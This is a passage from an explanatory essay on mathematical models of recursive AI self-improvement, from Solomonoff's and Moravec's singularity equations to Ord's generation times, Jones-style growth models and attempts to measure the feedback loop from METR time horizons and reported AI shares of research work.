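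Chalmers distinguishes Good's idea from a "speed explosion", in which the machines get faster without getting more intelligent. Suppose human-level AI systems design computer chips, and chip speed doubles every two years as the designers experience time. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months. Infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Chalmers accepts that the laws of physics would stop this process before it reached infinity.

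### Turning the argument into a date

Ray Solomonoff, a physicist by training who worked on the theory of machine learning, was the first to give the speed explosion a mathematical form. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, assumed that computing power per dollar doubled every four years because computer scientists were working on it, and that it would double faster if machines joined them. Let c be the size of the research community, x the computing power that a dollar buys and R the rate of spending on machine researchers. Both c and x start at 1:

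dc/dt = Rx and d(ln x)/dt = Ac

The constant A is 0.1733, which makes x double every four years for as long as c stays at 1. Combining the equations gives

dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

Because of the c², the community reaches infinite size at a finite date for any positive R. When R is 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys machines equal to the whole human community. Solomonoff calculated that the community would then reach infinite size in 4.6 years. With a tenth of that spending it would take 11.1 years, and with a hundredth, 21.5 years.

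He estimated that hardware equal to one brain cost $10 million in 1985. Ten thousand such machines, enough to match the world's computer scientists, would have cost $100 billion that year, but would cost only $100 million by 2025. If $10 million a year were spent from then on, his equations would reach infinity in about 2036. But his calculation assumes that someone already knows how to build a machine that solves problems as well as a scientist. He thought this required a general theory of problem solving, which could take 1 to 50 years to discover. His equations only describe what would happen after that discovery, so they can't predict its date.

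Solomonoff did not take the infinity literally, and predicted only that the community's capacity would grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years.

Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, modelled the period in which machines gradually take over from people. He assumed that each addition to the world's knowledge W multiplies computer speed V, so that V = e^W. If people alone add to knowledge at a steady pace, V grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. If computers also contribute in proportion to their speed, then

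dW/dt = 1 + V, which gives V = 1/(e^(−t) − 1)

and V reaches infinity at t = 0. The table compares this curve with the exponential that people would have produced alone, assuming that their work doubles computer speed every 18 months.

| Time before the singularity | Moravec's curve compared with the exponential |
|---|---|
| 10.8 years | 0.7% higher |
| 6.5 years | 5% higher |
| 4.3 years | 16% higher |
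| 2.2 years | 58% higher |
| 2.6 months | 10.5 times as high |

A forecaster who plotted computer speed in this world would see an ordinary exponential until a few years before the singularity. They could predict the singularity from the mechanism but not from the trend, which would give almost no sign that the mechanism was real.

Moravec called his assumption about knowledge "surely too optimistic", because new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete instead of multiplying its effect. He found that much weaker assumptions still led to infinity. In Moravec (2003), *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, he considered x growing at a rate of x^r. The singularity arrives at t = 1 when r is 2, at t = 10 when r is 1.1 and at t = 100 when r is 1.01. It disappears only when r falls to 1. A tiny difference in r can therefore determine whether there is a singularity, and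 its date depends on how far r is above 1.

Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, used a similar model to derive a date for the singularity. He measured AI by processor performance, which he took to double every 18 months, and assumed that humans were 100 times as intelligent as machines at the time. At that rate, machines would catch up in 10 years. They would then replace human engineers, and growth would become hyperbolic, with r equal to 2, reaching infinity 2.2 years later, in about 2032.

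The factor of 100 comes from a median estimate of the brain's computing power. Kendiukhov cites estimates ranging from 3 × 10¹³ to 10²⁵ operations per second. The highest would move his predicted singularity to about 2062. If the lowest is right, supercomputers passed the brain around 2002 and the singularity should have happened in about 2005.

The exponent in the growth law matters even more. If growth continues smoothly when machines take over, the final stage takes 2.2 years with an exponent of 2, but 22 years with 1.1 and 216 years with 1.01. Kendiukhov acknowledges that the present trend can't be used to tell which growth law will apply afterwards, since any law can match today's growth rate with a suitable constant. He hopes a gradual handover would make the new law visible in advance.

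### Why the length of a round matters

Ord showed that if AI capability A grows continuously at a rate of kA^r, it reaches infinity at a finite date only if r is greater than 1, and that it never does so at a rate of A log A. In practice, however, improvement comes in rounds, because a better AI system helps with research only after developers have designed, trained and deployed it.

Ord calls the duration of a round the generation time. If the generation time never falls below some positive minimum, only finitely many rounds fit before any date. Each round adds a finite amount, so capability stays finite however large the gains are. Ord proves that a singularity requires the generation times to have a finite sum and the gains to add up without limit.

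The table shows four versions of a process in which capability starts at 1 and doubles every round. The first round takes 12 months in all four.

| Length of later rounds | After 12 months | After 18 months | After 24 months | After 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 12 months | 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 6, 4, 3, 2.4 months and so on (12 divided by the number of the round) | 2 | 4 | 8 | 1,024 |
| Half as long each time, but never less than one month | 2 | 4 | 32 | 131,072 |
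| Half as long each time, without a minimum | 2 | 4 | Infinite | No meaningful value |

In the second row, rounds shrink towards zero too slowly to produce a singularity, because 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + … has no finite sum. In the third row, a minimum round length of one month removes the singularity and leaves exponential growth that multiplies capability by 4,096 every year. In the last row, capability would become infinite after 24 months even if each round added only 1 instead of doubling it. After 18 months, an observer could not tell the last three rows apart.

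Ord thinks there is very likely a minimum time for each round of improvement. Rewriting the software that surrounds a model may take seconds, but training a better model takes months, and developing a new way to print chips can take decades. AI could shorten each of these rounds without bringing any of them close to zero. Ord thinks the fastest rounds would soon run out of useful changes if nothing else in the system improved.

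He considers a path with four stages plausible. Progress starts at the pace of human research, speeds up as AI shortens the rounds, settles into a much faster exponential once the rounds can't get any shorter, and finally levels off. The ceiling might be set by the physical limits of intelligence, but silicon chips, neural networks or a shortage of suitable training data could each impose a much lower one, so an intelligence explosion could end well short of omniscience.

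This makes a literal singularity less likely, but Ord doesn't find that reassuring. If AI made research ten times as fast without changing the shape of the curve, society would face a decade of progress every year.

### Harder problems and bottlenecks

Good assumed that more capable designers would keep making more progress. They may not, if the remaining problems get harder faster than the designers improve. The economist Charles Jones included this possibility in a growth model he published in 1995:

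dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1 because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's efforts. A positive β means that ideas get harder to find as technology advances, so with a fixed number of researchers, the growth rate falls over time.

AI changes the model because better software also provides more researchers. If A is the efficiency of AI software and C the computing power devoted to research, the number of AI researchers is CA. Substituting this for L gives

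dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

With C fixed, growth now accelerates on its own if λ is larger than β. For example, if λ is 0.8 and β is 0.5, the exponent is 1.3 and the equation has a singularity. If β is instead 1.1, the exponent is 0.7 and growth slows. Jones's model therefore allows an explosion, and it reduces a philosophical dispute to the values of λ and β. As Ord notes, this version models growth in the quantity of AI labour, not a rise in intelligence.

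The philosopher David Thorstad argued in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that defenders of the hypothesis have not justified such strong growth assumptions. He cited evidence that ideas get harder to find. For example, the economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues found that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Thorstad also pointed to tasks such as chess, in which exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance.

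Ord has a good answer to claims that chess progress is linear. The Elo rating scale is logarithmic, so a steady rise in rating means that the odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially. But this doesn't establish that progress accelerates either. An explosion depends on how much a gain in rating or odds improves a system's ability to do AI research, which chess results can't show.

Bottlenecks are a separate problem. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, consider an AI system whose efficiency depends on two algorithms, only one of which AI can improve. If the two costs add up, total efficiency A satisfies

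1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

Suppose that A's two parts, A₁ and A₂, initially use equal resources, and that AI can improve only A₂. Even an infinite improvement in A₂ would only double A's efficiency. Progress would come in a burst, then stop until AI could also improve A₁. The need for human judgement, data or computing power for experiments could hold back research in the same way.

Such a spurt might still transform AI research. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish narrow abilities, such as optimising code, where a computer can check the results, from the broad abilities that matter to the economy. Progress in the narrow abilities could accelerate without speeding up progress in the broad ones.

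One reply is that more capable AI earns more money, which companies can spend on chips and data to remove the bottlenecks. This adds a second feedback loop, but a slower one, because factories and power plants take years to build. Chalmers responds to the objection from physical limits by arguing that human brains are unlikely to be anywhere near them. That would allow machines to become much more intelligent than humans, but it doesn't show that they could do so quickly.

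### How strong the feedback is now

Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure the loop. They ask when AI would produce "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning that progress would keep speeding up even if the number of human researchers and the computing power used for training stopped growing. The strength of the loop is the product of three quantities:

- how much algorithms improve when research effort increases
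- how much more capable AI adds to research effort
- how much better algorithms raise the capability of AI

If the product is greater than 1, a 1 percent improvement in algorithms leads to a further improvement of more than 1 percent, and progress accelerates by itself. The researchers measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. They calculated that, for this to happen, each additional point would have to raise research productivity by at least 15 percent. From reports of how much AI helps engineers, they estimated that the gain since coding agents arrived had been about 9 percent. They concluded that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" but appear to be getting stronger.

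On these figures, the strength of the loop is about 9/15, or 0.6. An improvement of 1 percent leads to another 0.6 percent, then 0.36 percent, and so on, for a total approaching 2.5 percent. If these gains had enough time to accumulate, progress would be about two and a half times as fast as without the feedback. At a strength of 0.9 it would be ten times as fast, but the acceleration would still not be self-sustaining.

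The gap between 9 and 15 percent is smaller than the uncertainty in the calculation. The required gain depends on how fast algorithms have been improving. Cunningham and colleagues list two estimates of that rate for the whole process of building a model, 3.5-fold and tenfold a year. The higher estimate is almost twice the lower on a logarithmic scale, so using it would nearly halve the required gain, other things being equal. The 9 percent figure is also uncertain, because engineers may misjudge how much AI helps them, and writing code faster does not speed up every part of research.

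In September 2026, the AI company Anthropic reported that its Claude models "led" 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who had led it. The company did not find a sustained doubling of the pace of progress.

Those results conflict less than they seem to. If Claude did 26 percent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the work would take 74 percent as long, making research only 1.35 times as fast. Under the same assumptions, AI would have to do half the work to double the pace. The real effect could be larger, since AI also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, since people have to check what AI produces.

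*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the general point that AI doing a larger share of the work does not by itself demonstrate sustained self-improvement. Sustained self-improvement requires the gains from one cycle to increase the capacity to make gains in the next.

Anthropic's percentage is also a poor basis for extrapolation. It rose from 1 to 26 percent in six months. If it kept multiplying at that rate, it would reach 100 percent about two and a half months later. If it instead kept rising by 25 percentage points every six months, it would reach 100 percent in about 18 months. Neither calculation allows for the possibility that AI was given the easiest work first.

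Companies could make the mechanism much easier to test. Cunningham and colleagues want them to publish how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending between people and computing, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. Ord wants them to report their generation times. He warns that even good measurements would have limits, because the loop could later strengthen or weaken. Whether growth is heading for a singularity depends on future growth as well as growth so far.

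### Extrapolating METR's time horizons

In the meantime, many forecasters extend a measured trend in what AI can do. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems and employs Cunningham, estimates how long skilled people need for a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then tests AI models on the same tasks. A model's 50 percent time horizon is how long skilled people need for tasks that the model completes half the time. It was about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

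Suppose that a forecaster wants to know when the horizon will reach 167 hours, roughly a month of full-time work. That requires

log₂(167/12) ≈ 3.8 doublings

METR's January 2026 update gives three doubling times, depending on where the data begin.

| Period used | Doubling time | Time from February 2026 to 167 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 11 months |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 16 months |
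| Since 2019 | 196 days | 24 months |

The same record therefore supports dates from early 2027 to early 2028. The shortest period is the best guide if something changed around 2024, such as the way companies train models, but it's also the most sensitive to a few unusual models. The longest period reduces that problem but gives weight to systems built with methods developers have since replaced. The record alone can't show which period is right, so a forecaster also needs an explanation of why progress sped up.

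The forecast also depends on the shape of the curve. Suppose the doubling time starts at 89 days and becomes 10 percent shorter with each doubling. The horizon would reach 167 hours, about a month of work, only about six weeks earlier than with a constant doubling time. But the doubling times would add up to 890 days, so the horizon would become infinite about a year and a half later, in mid-2028, while with a constant doubling time it would still be finite.

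METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because its longest tasks take people about 16 hours. It estimates a model's horizon by fitting a curve to the model's success rate on tasks of different lengths and finding the length at which the rate falls to 50 percent. If a model still succeeds on more than half of the longest tasks, that length lies beyond the data, and a few extra successes or failures can change the estimate greatly. METR would need a new set of much longer tasks to confirm a horizon of 167 hours.

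An infinite time horizon also wouldn't necessarily mean that an AI could do research as well as people. Ord compares the measure to the average time a machine runs before it fails. If a system has a 1 percent chance of failing in each hour of work, it has a 50 percent chance of completing a task of about 69 hours. Cutting the hourly risk to 0.1 percent raises that task length to about 690 hours, and eliminating the risk makes it infinite. The system would then be perfectly reliable at the kinds of tasks METR uses, but it might still be worse than people at learning from few examples or coming up with new ideas, and research may need both.
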